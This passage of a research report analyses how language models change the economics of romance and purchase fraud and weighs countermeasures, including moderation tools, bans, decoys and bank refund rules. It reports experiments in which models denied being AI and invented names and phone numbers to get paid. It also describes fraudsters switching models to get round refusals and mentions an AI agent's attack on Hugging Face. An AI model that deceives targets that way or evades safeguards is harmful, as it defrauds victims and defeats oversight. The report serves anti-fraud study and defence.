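But the category's figures could also be too high, because they include any complaint that refers to AI, even if the scammer used none. An investment scammer may promise profits from an "AI trading system" that doesn't exist, and if a victim repeats this to the FBI, the complaint would count. This may partly explain why investment fraud has the highest share in the table. iTnews calls the $632 million "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, but the FBI's definition doesn't require confirmation that AI was used.

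Even when a scammer did use AI, the category counts the victim's whole loss. Some of those victims would have lost the same money if a person had written the messages. The $893 million therefore measures losses in frauds where someone mentioned AI, not the damage that AI caused.

People aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.2% of all complaints, but reported 39% of the AI losses. Scammers probably don't use models less on the group that loses the most money. Older victims may be less likely to suspect AI or to mention it.

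### Do groups that buy AI tools earn more?

In 2026, Chainalysis published a comparison of scam operations whose cryptocurrency addresses had sent money to sellers of AI tools, such as face-swap software, and operations with no such payments. Those that had paid the sellers took in $3.2 million each on average, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for the others.

AI may not be the reason that scams with payments to AI sellers are more profitable. Larger operations buy more of everything and can better afford new tools. They also use more addresses, which gives an analyst more chances to find a payment to an AI seller.

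An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that small operations take in $500,000 and large ones $4 million, whether or not they use AI tools. If 75% of the operations that buy the tools are large, the buyers average about $3.1 million. If only 6% of the non-buyers are large, the non-buyers average $710,000. In this example, the difference in size alone produces almost the same gap as the one Chainalysis found.

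The comparison group is also flawed, because scammers who use a free ChatGPT account or pay for one by card leave no payment on the blockchain and are counted as not using AI. If the insiders are right about how common ChatGPT is, most operations in that group were using it, and the comparison measures only what buying from particular sellers adds to that assistance.

A better test would follow the same operations before and after their first payment to an AI seller, and compare them with operations of similar size that never made one. If the buyers' income rose faster, that would be much stronger evidence. Chainalysis also sells monitoring services, which gives it a commercial reason to stress a growing threat, though that doesn't make its figures wrong.

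### How much is replacement

Almost all large romance-baiting operations were probably using language models to assist their workers by 2025. Insiders described this use, developers built it into their software, and OpenAI found scammers using its service in the same ways. We still don't know whether this raised the groups' income, or by how much.

The evidence that these tools replace workers is much thinner. The dating apps did the work of about 169 chat workers, less than 0.1% of the roughly 300,000 people thought to work in scam centers in Southeast Asia. The studio still paid people for video calls, and it sold chat, not fake investments. None of the evidence above documents a romance-baiting group that runs its trust-building stage without workers.

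The lack of evidence that criminal groups have replaced their workers with language models is less reassuring now than it would have been in early 2025. A group that did this with an open-weight model would leave no trafficking survivors to interview and no account for an AI company to ban, and its victims would probably not know. The moderately sized open-weight models in the *Cheap Date?* simulation could already carry out the steps of a simple romance fraud. Some groups may well be trying this, and evidence of it would be slow to appear.

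Assistance from a model can also reduce the number of workers even if no conversation is fully automated. If approving a model's draft takes less than half as long as writing a message, the Myanmar division could keep up the same conversations with about 120 chat workers instead of 260. Its managers might prefer to keep all 260 and write to more people, particularly while trafficked labor remains cheap.

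Estimates of the workforce are too rough to show which of these is happening. The industry could have shed tens of thousands of workers since 2024 without the estimates changing.

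## Which constraint limits fraud once conversation is cheap

Suppose a group does replace its chat workers with software. How much more money it makes, and how many more people it defrauds, depends on what else the group needs. A small model can combine the stages:

> victims per month = the smallest of four capacities: accounts and contacts, conversations, closers, cash-out

Each capacity is the number of victims the group could handle per month if nothing else limited it. The smallest capacity is the binding constraint. The profit identity then gives the group's profit.

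### A division of 300 people

In the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, about 261 of the 300 staff contacted people and built trust, and the other 39 did everything else. The other numbers in this table are assumptions, chosen so that each chat worker brings in about $10,000 a month, as in the earlier estimates.

| Capacity | Assumptions | Victims per month |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and contacts | 20,000 accounts reach 1,000 people each; one person in 1,000 starts a long conversation, and one in 100 of those pays | 200 |
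| Conversations | 261 workers hold about 46 month-long conversations each; one in 100 ends in a payment | 120 |
| Closers | 15 closers take eight new victims each | 120 |
| Cash-out | Launderers can move $3.3 million, at $22,000 per victim | 150 |

The number of conversations matches what closers can handle because a sensible manager would adjust the number of chat workers. The manager would bring in more if closers sat idle and would need fewer if trusting victims had to wait for a closer.

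Suppose software takes over 90% of the chat work. The division then needs 26 chat workers instead of 261, and its staff falls from 300 to 65. If everyone costs the same, payroll falls by 78%. But closers and launderers probably cost more than trafficked workers. If a chat worker costs $1,200 a month, a closer $6,000 and each of the other 24 staff $3,000, payroll falls by 59%. If a chat worker costs $400, payroll falls by 35%.

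The number of victims stays at 120 because the 15 closers were already busy. To defraud more people, the group has to add closers, and then it reaches the next limit.

| Situation | Limit | Victims | Money kept (70%) | Wages and software | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the chatting | Conversations and closers | 120 | $1.85 million | $0.48 million | $1.37 million |
| Software does 90% of it | Closers | 120 | $1.85 million | $0.21 million | $1.64 million |
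| The same, with 19 closers | Cash-out | 150 | $2.31 million | $0.24 million | $2.07 million |
| The same, with 25 closers and more launderers | Accounts | 200 | $3.08 million | $0.28 million | $2.80 million |

The table uses the higher wage for chat workers and the earlier price of an open-weight model, plus $10,000 a month for developers. It leaves out the cost of accounts, rent and bribes.

Software alone saves the group $264,000 a month, which raises the money it has left over by 19%. Launderers could cancel that gain by raising their cut by ten percentage points.

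The group could also have reached 200 victims without software by hiring 174 more chat workers, and it would still have had about $2.3 million left after paying them. If real groups had not expanded that far, wages can't have been the reason. They may have been short of people, since compounds pay up to $2,000 per recruit and then have to house and guard them. Software would help them grow in that case, but it would mostly cut their costs if they were short of accounts, closers or launderers.

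### How firm the limits are

The closers' capacity is the least certain number. If each closer could handle 16 victims a month instead of eight, software alone would raise the number of victims to 150, where cash-out becomes the limit. Groups could also train new closers from the 235 chat workers that software frees, and the division needs only ten of them to be good enough. The training might take months, so a shortage of closers looks temporary.

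The account limit depends on how long platforms leave accounts open. If each account reached 500 people instead of 1,000, the division could get only 100 victims a month. Accounts would then have been the limit even before the division used software, so the software would save on wages without adding victims.

A group can probably always cash out more money if it accepts a worse rate, because the Chinese-language laundering networks handle far more than one division brings in. But it still needs accounts to receive the money. Satyam and colleagues treat mule accounts as a finite pool that decoys gradually use up. A scammer can protect the accounts by questioning targets for longer, but that also delays payment from real victims.

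If a more persuasive model led two conversations in 100 to end in a payment instead of one, the same accounts would produce twice as many victims, and so would the same chat workers. The 15 closers could still handle only 120 victims.

### Three effects that look alike

Cheap conversation can lower the cost of existing fraud, let existing groups defraud more people, or let newcomers commit fraud without a scam compound. Each of these changes would leave different evidence, though news stories tend to treat them all as "AI-driven fraud".

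| What to watch | Existing fraud gets cheaper | Existing groups expand | Newcomers enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in compounds | Falls | Steady, or falls slowly | Little change at first |
| Number of victims | Little change | Rises | Rises |
| Average loss | Little change | Falls if groups accept poorer targets | Probably falls |
| Prices of accounts and mules | Little change | Rise | Rise |
| Number of separate groups | Little change | Little change | Rises |

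Counting the separate groups is the best way to tell whether existing groups are expanding or new ones are entering. Blockchain analysts could estimate the number from unconnected sets of receiving addresses, though one group may use many sets.

Figures from Lloyds, a British bank, show how hard the data are to interpret without such a count. SmarterArticles' *Romance Fraud Targets Gen Z* (2026) states that romance-scam reports to the bank rose 24% in the year to August 2026, while the average loss fell 20% to £4,078. This implies that total losses barely changed. Reports from people aged 18 to 24 rose 59%. New fraudsters running small scams would produce this pattern, but so would established groups accepting poorer targets or young victims becoming less ashamed to report. Across British banks as a whole, however, romance-fraud losses rose 23% in 2025.

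The frauds that companies catch are often run by existing organizations. In August 2026 OpenAI banned the accounts of an operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and scams involving fake police, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. An organization that runs several frauds at once may be expanding, but a ban doesn't show whether ChatGPT made the expansion possible.

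### Newcomers without a compound

A crew of three that uses a cheap model needs no dormitories, guards or recruiters. Suppose it runs 800 month-long conversations for about $530 in model fees, and eight victims pay. Without skilled closers, the crew gets $5,000 from each victim instead of $22,000. It keeps 60% of the $40,000 total, or $24,000.

For a crew that has to contact 800,000 people to start 800 conversations, the price of a usable account matters far more than the price of conversation. At 1,000 people per account, the crew needs 800 accounts. If they cost $1 each, it makes a large profit. If every account needs a $70 identity, the accounts cost $56,000 and the crew loses money. It breaks even at about $29 per account.

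In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, running both sides of every conversation cost about 2.5 cents for each payment obtained. The seller asked for $70, or half up front if the buyer hesitated. The experiment did not include the marketplace accounts, listings and payment accounts, which a newcomer to fraud would still have to find.

AI may loosen the account limit too. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from the company Human Security that AI is making it much easier to run a phone farm, a bank of phones that one operator uses to control many accounts. Human Security sells protection against this kind of fraud, so it has a reason to stress the threat. But if it is right, newcomers will have easier access to accounts, the input they lack most.

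Newcomers can buy what they lack if the sellers are honest. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio doubt that open criminal markets work as well as people suppose, because it makes little sense to sell stolen data for a small fraction of its value. Guarantee marketplaces partly solve the problem of dishonest sellers for today's scammers.

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) looked at where beginners might learn. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, from February 2018 to January 2026. Generative AI had spread quickly in the communities that share hacking skills, stolen card data and fraud techniques, but had barely reached those devoted to forged documents, banks and laundering.

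That fits the idea that AI makes fraud easier to learn without making money easier to move. But the forum deals more with card and bank fraud than with romance fraud, and its posts show what people discuss, not what they do. About 72% of the 50,761 accounts posted about only one stage. These may be specialists who would have to buy the other stages from someone else, but most of them posted briefly and never came back, so many may only have been curious.

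### A shared pool of victims

The model so far treats one group alone. If every group gets cheap conversation, they compete for the same victims. Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, studied this problem for phishing, in which criminals trick people into typing their passwords into fake websites. They borrowed a model from the economics of fishing:

> growth of the pool = f(X) − m·H(X, E)

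*X* is the money that phishers could steal, and *f(X)* is how fast it would grow back if they left it alone. *H* is what they steal, which depends on *X* and on their total effort, *E*. *m* is how much the pool shrinks for each dollar stolen. It is at least 1, and may be higher because victims may become careful with the rest of their money.

The pool is stable when thefts, multiplied by *m*, equal growth. More effort keeps the pool smaller, so total takings rise with effort up to a peak and then fall. A single owner would stop adding effort at or before the peak. But nobody owns the pool, so newcomers keep arriving until the average takings per hour of phishing fall to the cost of an hour, including the wage they gave up elsewhere.

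Suppose, using invented numbers, that an hour of fraud brings in $40 when hardly anyone does it, and 40 cents less for every 1,000 hours that all fraudsters together work in a month.

| Cost of an hour | Hours worked | Average takings per hour | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 25,000 | $30 | $750,000 |
| $20 | 50,000 | $20 | $1,000,000 |
| $10 | 75,000 | $10 | $750,000 |
| $2 | 95,000 | $2 | $190,000 |

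If automation cuts the cost from $10 to $2, the criminals work harder and steal about a quarter as much. The first to automate profit only until others copy them. Herley says in Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* that "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs". Honest people gain less than the last column suggests, because they receive more fraudulent messages and trust email less. Herley and Florêncio think the lost trust matters more than the stolen money.

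If automation instead cuts the cost from $30 to $20, total theft rises by a third. So the argument depends on which side of the peak an industry starts from. Herley and Florêncio argue that phishing had to be past the peak, because an industry with open entry keeps growing until it gets there, unless the hours needed to reach the peak would cost more than the total stolen there. They also cite a survey in which 66% of people had already received phishing emails, so few fresh targets remained.

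Both exceptions may apply to romance baiting, because a courtship takes weeks of labor and a compound needs land, guards and protection from the police. In one historical example, English privateers lost their excess profits within four years. Large romance-baiting groups have taken in billions a year since at least 2021, which suggests that something has kept competitors out. If so, cheap conversation could push losses up to a peak before they fell. Reported American losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud grew from $5.8 billion in 2024 to about $7.2 billion in 2025, while workers were using ChatGPT every day. Better reporting could explain some of the increase, but the figures do not yet show the pool shrinking.

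Their evidence that phishing paid badly is also a shaky guide to other frauds. They estimated US losses at $61 million a year by assuming that each victim lost $200, the median in one survey. Using that survey's mean of $886 would give about $270 million. They distrusted the mean because a few exaggerated claims can inflate it, but in romance baiting a few very large losses make up much of the money taken.

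Better persuasion could also enlarge the pool of victims. Herley and Florêncio exclude people who are too savvy to fall for phishing, but some of them might trust a friend who has written to them every day for a month. If persuasion doubled the pool, and depleting it took twice as many hours, every total in the table would double. At $2 an hour criminals would steal $380,000, still about half of what they stole at $10 from the smaller pool. The pool would have to grow almost fourfold to match the total at $10. Nobody knows whether language models can enlarge it that much, and the week-long trial with a harmless app is too weak a test.

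### Trust that delays checking

*When Trust Attracts Fraud*, a September 2026 paper by Xieyu Yin and Fenghua Wen, economists at Central South University in Changsha, examines what draws fraudsters to one market over another. SmarterArticles describes it as an abstract model of sellers, signals and markets that does not mention dating. The paper opens with the claim that "trust can attract fraud when it delays verification".

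An invented example shows how delay could matter in romance fraud. Suppose a fraudster needs 30 days before the first payment, and on each day a target has a 5% chance of checking who the person is. About 21% of targets reach day 30 without checking. If people on a more trusting site have a 2% chance each day, 55% get that far. The same number of conversations there produces more than twice as many victims, so fraudsters have a reason to move to that site. If the fraud takes only four days, 81% and 92% of targets reach the end without checking, and the choice of site matters much less.

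The example assumes that a check exposes the fraud and that fraudsters can tell where people check late. It also assumes that they can easily move to those places, which is more realistic now that software can write in the local language.

SmarterArticles cites a 2023 British survey in which only 27% of people aged 18 to 24 said they always check whether an unexpected contact can be trusted, compared with more than 60% of those over 55. Since then, reports to Lloyds have risen fastest among young people. But people over 65 still lost 55% of the money. Criminals target people with savings as well as people who are trusting.

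Checking early also helps only if the buyer verifies the details the seller gives. The most suspicious buyers in Squire's furniture experiment wanted evidence that they could trace the seller, such as a full name or phone number. Three of the models made up those details and got paid in 12, 15 and 19 of 30 conversations each with such buyers. Real buyers may be harder to fool.

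## Countermeasures aimed at models, messages and fake media

Levchenko and colleagues ranked the steps of the spam business by how much each cost to replace and how much income the spammer lost in the meantime. Measures against fraud that uses AI can be judged the same way. Closing an account does little harm to a crew that can buy another for a dollar within the hour.

### Safeguards inside the model

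Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and several also offer separate moderation tools that check messages for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three of these tools on 250 romance-baiting chats that a language model wrote using tactics from a scam manual. Experts on this kind of fraud reviewed 40% of the chats. Each chat covered seven days of contact and trust building, with 30 to 50 messages a day, and ended before the extraction stage. The researchers counted a chat as flagged if a tool flagged any message in it.

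| Type of chat | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective API (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary conversation | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers read the flagged romance-baiting messages and found that every flag was a mistake, so they put the true detection rate at 0.0%. OpenAI's tool, for example, had classed a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. The tools check one message at a time, and each message in these two stages looks friendly. Llama Guard did well on tax scams because those contain threats and demands for money.

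The length of romance-baiting chats probably explains much of why OpenAI's tool flagged them 47 times as often as ordinary ones, even if the stated reason was wrong. A tool that wrongly flags one message in 1,350 will flag about 19% of 280-message chats.

Leading commercial models also denied being AI whenever the researchers had told them to play a person.

The same blind spot limits the safeguards that stopped closed models early in the *Cheap Date?* simulation. Those safeguards probably reacted to the explicit request for a bank transfer. A model that replaced only a compound's chat workers would never have to make that request.

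Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, built a filter for requests that look more innocent. They wrote 110 test requests, half from people who wanted help manipulating someone and half from people who feared they were being manipulated. The filter checks the model's draft answer and replaces it if it would help a manipulator. With the filter, a small open-weight model gave no harmful help, according to an AI judge, and refused manipulators 33.6 percentage points more often than with general safety instructions. It also gave potential victims more protective advice.

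But the judge's scores also determined which answers the filter blocked. A harmful answer that the judge missed would have passed the filter and been counted as safe. The filter also protects people only if the model's operator installs it, which a fraud group would not do.

An operator needs only one model that complies, and switching models takes only a small change in the software. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Meta's open-weight model Muse stopped selling and warned the buyer in 55 of its 120 conversations, while the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek never warned anyone and refused once.

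A safeguard that fraudsters don't notice may hurt them more than a refusal. A fraudster who got Grok's refusals would know at once to try something else. Claude Opus usually agreed to payment on delivery instead, and half of the time its messages did not mention that it had dropped the plan. The fraudster would then see a normal conversation but receive no money.

### Bans and shared evidence

Providers can also close the accounts of customers who use their models for fraud. OpenAI banned three accounts after AP shared its findings on two sets of scam software. Buyers of that software had taken in tens of millions of dollars, according to the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs. But one of the programs that Di Girolamo examined already lets users switch models if they lose access to one.

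A ban would hurt the dating-app studio more, because a single company's model ran most of the profiles on its apps. Thousands of personas would stop replying until the studio moved them to another model and adjusted its instructions.

Spokoyny and colleagues made such a move while building their decoy victims, including Jason. OpenAI's models and an older Llama model often refused parts of the role, such as giving out personal details, and their messages sounded unnatural. The team switched to two newer open-weight models, which followed instructions better and cost about $2 a day at peak use. If a university team can do this in the middle of a project, a syndicate with its own developers can too.

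People who use open-weight models may still depend on a provider, however. Spokoyny and colleagues rented theirs from Fireworks, which runs such models for customers. Companies like this also keep records and can close accounts. To avoid them all, a group has to run the model on its own computers and employ someone to maintain them. Bans would therefore cost small crews more if companies that host open-weight models also enforced them.

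A model provider can compare all its customers, so it may notice many accounts that use the same personas or translate the same script. It usually can't see who received the messages or where the money went. The victim and the dating site can see some of that, but not which account generated the text.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 attack by an AI agent on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed something odd in one of its own tests. Nobody knew that the two were the same event until the investigations connected.

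Companies could share account names, phone numbers and payment addresses to make these connections sooner. AP reports that American officials have asked technology companies to cooperate voluntarily, while Britain, the European Union, Australia and Singapore have introduced rules with financial penalties for companies that do too little against scams. The most useful details to share are those that cost the group most to replace, such as a receiving bank account rather than a chatbot login.

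### Warning the person who gets the messages

A phone or messaging app can follow a conversation and warn the user if it looks like a scam, but most conversations are honest, so false alarms can outnumber correct warnings. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 conversations are e-commerce scams and that a warning system performs as Llama Guard did in Gressel and colleagues' test. It would catch 76 of the scams and raise about 400 false alarms, roughly five for every correct warning. The true number of false alarms could be much higher or lower, because the test's 0.4% false alarm rate comes from one wrongly flagged chat out of 250. A rate of 2% would also be consistent with that result and would mean 26 false alarms for each correct warning, enough that people will learn to dismiss the warnings.

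For romance baiting, Gressel and colleagues suggest software that checks the whole conversation for patterns, such as intimacy that grows quickly and then turns to money. They did not test this idea. The warning might also come too late, because by the time money comes up, the victim may trust the persona more than the warning.

Scammers often ask to move to another app well before they give payment details. In Spokoyny and colleagues' decoy conversations, 63% of scammers asked to move, typically within the first two dozen messages, while payment details usually appeared after about 70. A dating site could show a short warning when someone asks to move. The warning would often be wrong, since honest people swap phone numbers too, but it would take them only a few seconds to read. Scammers can't easily avoid triggering it, because the site can keep monitoring them if they stay.

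After the move, only software on the phone can check the messages, since the phone has to decrypt them to display them. Some scammers also prepare their targets for warnings. In the decoy conversations, they brought up scams and asked whether the target had ever come across one.

### Decoy victims

Spokoyny and colleagues' system, Chatterbox, used 37 personas with jobs, families, hobbies and generated selfies. Their accounts on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky liked and reposted popular content but never wrote to anyone first. When a stranger made contact, a researcher decided whether it looked like a scam and chose an opening reply. A language model then wrote the messages, and people approved the early ones and checked in regularly after that. The model played someone eager to make money but bad with payment apps, so that scammers would offer one payment method after another.

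Over seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 scam accounts contacted the decoys, and the system talked with 568 of them. The conversations that developed averaged 44 messages over about eight days, and the longest lasted 46 days. Scammers revealed a payment account, link or other contact detail in 17% of conversations, and in 37% of those that moved to WhatsApp. Only about 3% produced a cryptocurrency address.

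Decoys also waste scammers' time. The scammers sent 21,096 messages in these conversations, which took about $274 of labor at the estimated 1.3 cents per message for a worker who costs $400 a month. The researchers paid roughly $100 in model fees. If an open-weight model had written the scammers' messages at 0.1 cents each, the scammers would have spent about $21, or about a fifth of what the researchers paid. The researchers' $100 also excludes pay for the people who supervised the system.

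Xing, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Your Token Is Gone*, propose wasting the scammer's computing budget instead. Their decoy gives the scammer's model a mathematical task, and the model keeps starting again because its answers fail its own checks. In one simulated run this used 249,813 tokens in 15 rounds, which would cost between 15 and 62 cents at the prices Spokoyny and colleagues paid. The 300-person division in the earlier example saved $264,000 a month by switching to software, so defenders would have to set off this trap more than 400,000 times a month to cancel the saving. A fraud group could also stop the trap by limiting how much its model writes.

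Decoys are more useful for the information they collect than for the scammers' time they waste. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluated a decoy system that had already dealt with real scammers. Satyam and colleagues used its records of more than 2,600 conversations for their simulations, and report that scammers revealed account details in about 32% of the conversations that got far enough, after about ten exchanges. Romance baiters take longer to reveal theirs, so decoys need to keep them talking longer.

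In Satyam and colleagues' simulations, each group started with 50 mule accounts and lost one whenever a decoy learned its details. The accounts ran out in all 16 campaigns. When conversation became eight times cheaper, scammers gave up on fewer targets and revealed more to decoys, so the accounts ran out after 543 conversations instead of 758.

Real groups can rent more accounts, which the simulation didn't allow. At an invented price of $500 each, 50 new accounts cost $25,000, or $46 for each of those 543 conversations. A romance-baiting group could afford that if one conversation in 100 brings in $22,000, an average of $220 per conversation. The furniture fraud couldn't afford it, because two-thirds of its targets would have to pay $70 each just to cover the accounts.

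The simulated scammers lost money overall once decoys made up 55% to 60% of the people they dealt with. A small number of decoys could reach that share because decoys nearly always answer and real people rarely do. If one real person in 1,000 starts a long conversation, 12 decoys among 10,000 contacts would make up about 55% of those conversations.

Like scammers, decoys need phone numbers and accounts that platforms tolerate. Spokoyny and colleagues shared eight WhatsApp accounts among their 37 personas. A platform that ran its own decoys would avoid much of this problem.

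Scammers would respond to decoys by testing targets harder, though this would also put off some real victims. They asked for a selfie in a fifth of the Chatterbox conversations, and many asked whether the target was real. In the simulations, when scammers became modestly better at spotting decoys, the share of conversations that exposed an account fell from 23% to about 11%. When the decoys also became better at imitating victims, the share rose to 30%. These results depend on values the researchers chose.

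A decoy could also help a provider find the account behind an automated scammer. Chocron and colleagues suggest that an investigator write messages with an unusual combination of ordinary features, such as particular writing habits. The provider then searches its records from the same few minutes for a conversation with that combination. In a test on invented conversations, the search found 96.4% of the marked ones and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others.

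At a 1.5% false-match rate, testing 100,000 conversations would produce 1,500 false matches, so the investigator would have to repeat the test with a new combination. If the errors were independent, about 22 false matches would remain after a second round. Rewriting each message before it reaches the model cut the detection rate to 83%. A scammer who knew the full list of possible features and rewrote each one cut it to 19%. The method also can't find a group that runs a model on its own computers.

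### Detecting fakes or checking another way

Detection software looks for traces left by face swaps and voice clones. In Firc and colleagues' laboratory test, it was good at telling which of two video sessions used a face swap, but a phone has to judge each call without another to compare it with. If the scores in that test follow two bell curves of equal width, software that wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls would catch about 25% of face-swapped calls in which people sat still and 83% of those in which they moved. If one call in 1,000 were fake, the software would raise about ten false alarms for every fake call.

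These errors would probably grow outside the laboratory, where fraudsters can switch to software the detector's makers have never seen. Xing and colleagues note that tools for recognizing AI-written text also become less reliable when the model changes or someone edits the text. Many honest people also use AI to polish their messages.

Even a perfect deepfake detector would not expose a scam compound's hired human models who show their real faces, and it might reassure the victim. Gressel and colleagues suggest asking an online friend to do something that people still do better than language models, such as certain counting tasks, but a trafficked worker would pass that test.

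Calling back on a number the victim already had works even if the victim can't tell that the call is fake. A mother who gets a call that sounds like her son crying can hang up and ring his usual number. To beat this check, the scammer would have to take over the son's phone, which is much harder than copying his voice. The scammer will probably insist that she stay on the line, or say that the phone is broken. A family can prepare for this by agreeing on a code word.

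Companies can routinely confirm payments by phone. If a finance department confirms 5,000 payments a year and each call takes five minutes of work at $50 an hour, the calls cost about $21,000 a year. The €220,000 that the energy company lost would cover more than ten years of these calls.

A buyer who checks a seller by phone has to get the number from somewhere other than the conversation. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi gave the most suspicious type of buyer an invented phone number in 16 conversations and got paid every time. A real buyer could call the number, but a real fraudster can supply one that an accomplice answers.

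Victims of romance fraud usually have no independent number to call, because everything they know about the persona came from the fraudster. If the persona proposes an investment, they can still look up the company in a financial regulator's register. Fraudsters sometimes borrow the name of a registered firm, so victims also need to contact the firm using the details in the register.

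## Countermeasures aimed at accounts, payments and compounds

Even a group that has replaced its chat workers with software needs accounts for sending messages and receiving money. Most large groups also still house hundreds of workers in compounds. Britain and Singapore have tightened their rules on payments and accounts since 2024 and have published figures from before and after the changes. There is less evidence on compounds, and most of it comes from satellite images and device data.

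### Refunds as an incentive for banks

On 7 October 2024, British banks and payment firms became liable for most domestic transfers that fraudsters trick their customers into making. The customer's bank must refund the money within five business days, up to £85,000, and then split the cost equally with the bank that received it. The customer's bank may deduct up to £100 from the refund and may refuse customers who were careless. Britain is the only country that requires such refunds, as Seers reported for Reuters.

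Refunding victims takes nothing away from the fraudster, but it gives banks a reason to look harder at new customers and odd payments. Previously, a bank that held a mule's account usually lost nothing. Now, if the account receives five payments of £4,000 before the bank closes it, the bank owes £10,000.

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the victim makes the transfer herself. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), written for the payments regulator, compares losses in the rule's first year with those in 2023. Monthly losses were about 21% lower, a reduction of £73 million a year. The rule took effect at every bank at once, so there were no unaffected banks for comparison.

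They did find that the five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut them by at most 23%. Firms that start from an unusually bad year tend to improve anyway. But several firms said in interviews that liability had led them to tighten controls or tighten them sooner, so the rule probably caused part of the fall.

Banks refunded about as much money as before, because total losses fell but the share they refunded rose from 54% to 65%. They spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and claims handling, which leaves a net gain of £17 million to £29 million.

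Some of the fraud seems to have moved abroad. The rule excludes international transfers, and losses on those rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused that whole increase, the net result falls to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain, even with Frontier's allowance for scams not yet reported. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already climbing in 2023.

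The rule covers romance baiting worse than any other fraud. A.H. wired money from her bank to her own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and sent it on from there. A British bank would not have to refund that payment, because the rule excludes payments to exchanges and payments between a customer's own accounts. Victims also have to report within 13 months. Frontier cites 594 investment-fraud cases from a claims firm, whose clients took up to 18 months on average to report. People who hire a claims firm may be slower than most, but many victims will probably miss the deadline. Frontier collected its data in December 2025, too early to judge any fraud that victims take this long to report.

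Total losses have kept rising. British bank customers lost £576 million to this kind of fraud in 2025, before refunds, 19% more than in 2024, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body. Losses rose another 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Frontier attributes the 2025 increase to UK Finance recording cases when banks close them, because many investment frauds closed in 2025 had happened before the rule.

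That explanation works less well for 2026. The number of cases rose 25%, and about 69% of them were purchase scams, in which the buyer pays for something that never arrives. These cost about £690 each, and buyers notice them fairly quickly. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which wrote the refund rule, counted 58,400 refundable claims in the first quarter of 2026, 6% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025. Some of the growth may therefore be in payments the rule doesn't cover. Which? (2026), a consumer group, points to sharp increases in two such types, international transfers and transfers within one bank. Cheap conversation also saves a fraudster the most, relative to the payment, in small purchase frauds, though these figures can't show whether software played a part.

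Refunds do not seem to have made customers reckless, as some people predicted they would. Banks have rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, although several told Frontier that the standard is hard to apply. Only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, so it can't have changed most people's behavior.

### Slowing and stopping payments

Since 2020, large British banks have checked whether the name a customer types matches the name on the receiving account. The check helps when a fraudster poses as someone the customer already pays, such as a builder whose invoice the fraudster has altered. UK Finance reports that losses to invoice fraud, fake executives and other impersonation fell to record lows in 2025, while losses to purchase, investment and romance fraud reached record highs. Banks' other controls and public campaigns also contributed to the record lows.

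Payment Expert (2026) describes the growing kinds of fraud as "malicious payee" fraud, in which the victim knowingly pays the named recipient, who then disappears. For example, a romance fraudster can give the victim a mule's real name and describe the mule as a business partner. Singapore's banks had a related problem with a payment service that let customers display a nickname. Scammers used nicknames to pose as other people or organizations, and the banks withdrew the feature on 6 June 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

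Delays give victims, or people close to them, time to think. Singapore's major banks make customers wait after they raise a transfer limit or change their contact details, and since October 2025 they have blocked or held transfers that would drain a large balance. One British payment firm that combined holds with warnings and closer monitoring told Frontier that its losses were about 50% below its own forecast.

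Delaying a payment by a day could stop a fake family emergency, which works only until the victim reaches the relative who is supposedly in trouble. A delay does much less against romance baiting. A victim who has written to someone for six weeks will wait another day, and the scammer can use software to reassure her in the meantime at almost no cost.

Singapore went further with a law that took effect on 1 July 2025. If a victim insists on paying a scammer, the police can order banks to suspend her accounts and credit. According to The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*, an order lasts 30 days, the police can renew it up to five times, and the victim can still withdraw money for living expenses. The case for the law included the example of a 64-year-old woman who gave S$400,000 to a supposed lover.

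The police had issued only 18 orders by the end of June 2026. Singapore recorded 37,308 scams in 2025, according to VietnamPlus' *Singapore records first-ever decline in scam cases* (2026). The orders are a last resort, and the threat of one may persuade other victims to stop sending money, but the count would not include those cases.

Of the first 12 orders, the police lifted one because the person no longer seemed at risk, and two lasted as long as the law allows, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). The banks said softer restrictions, such as transfer limits, would need major changes to their systems, and the government decided not to pursue these restrictions for now.

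Six months is a long time to keep a victim hopeful, but the messages cost little. At 22 a day, the total is 3,960 messages, which would cost about $51 with a worker paid $400 a month and $4 with a cheap open-weight model. The order's main strength is that it gives the police and the victim's family the same six months to talk to her.

British bank branches have a more modest version, in which staff who suspect fraud can call the police. They made 12,034 such calls in 2025, which UK Finance says saved customers £58.8 million. That is about £4,900 a call, but the scheme only works when the victim comes to a branch.
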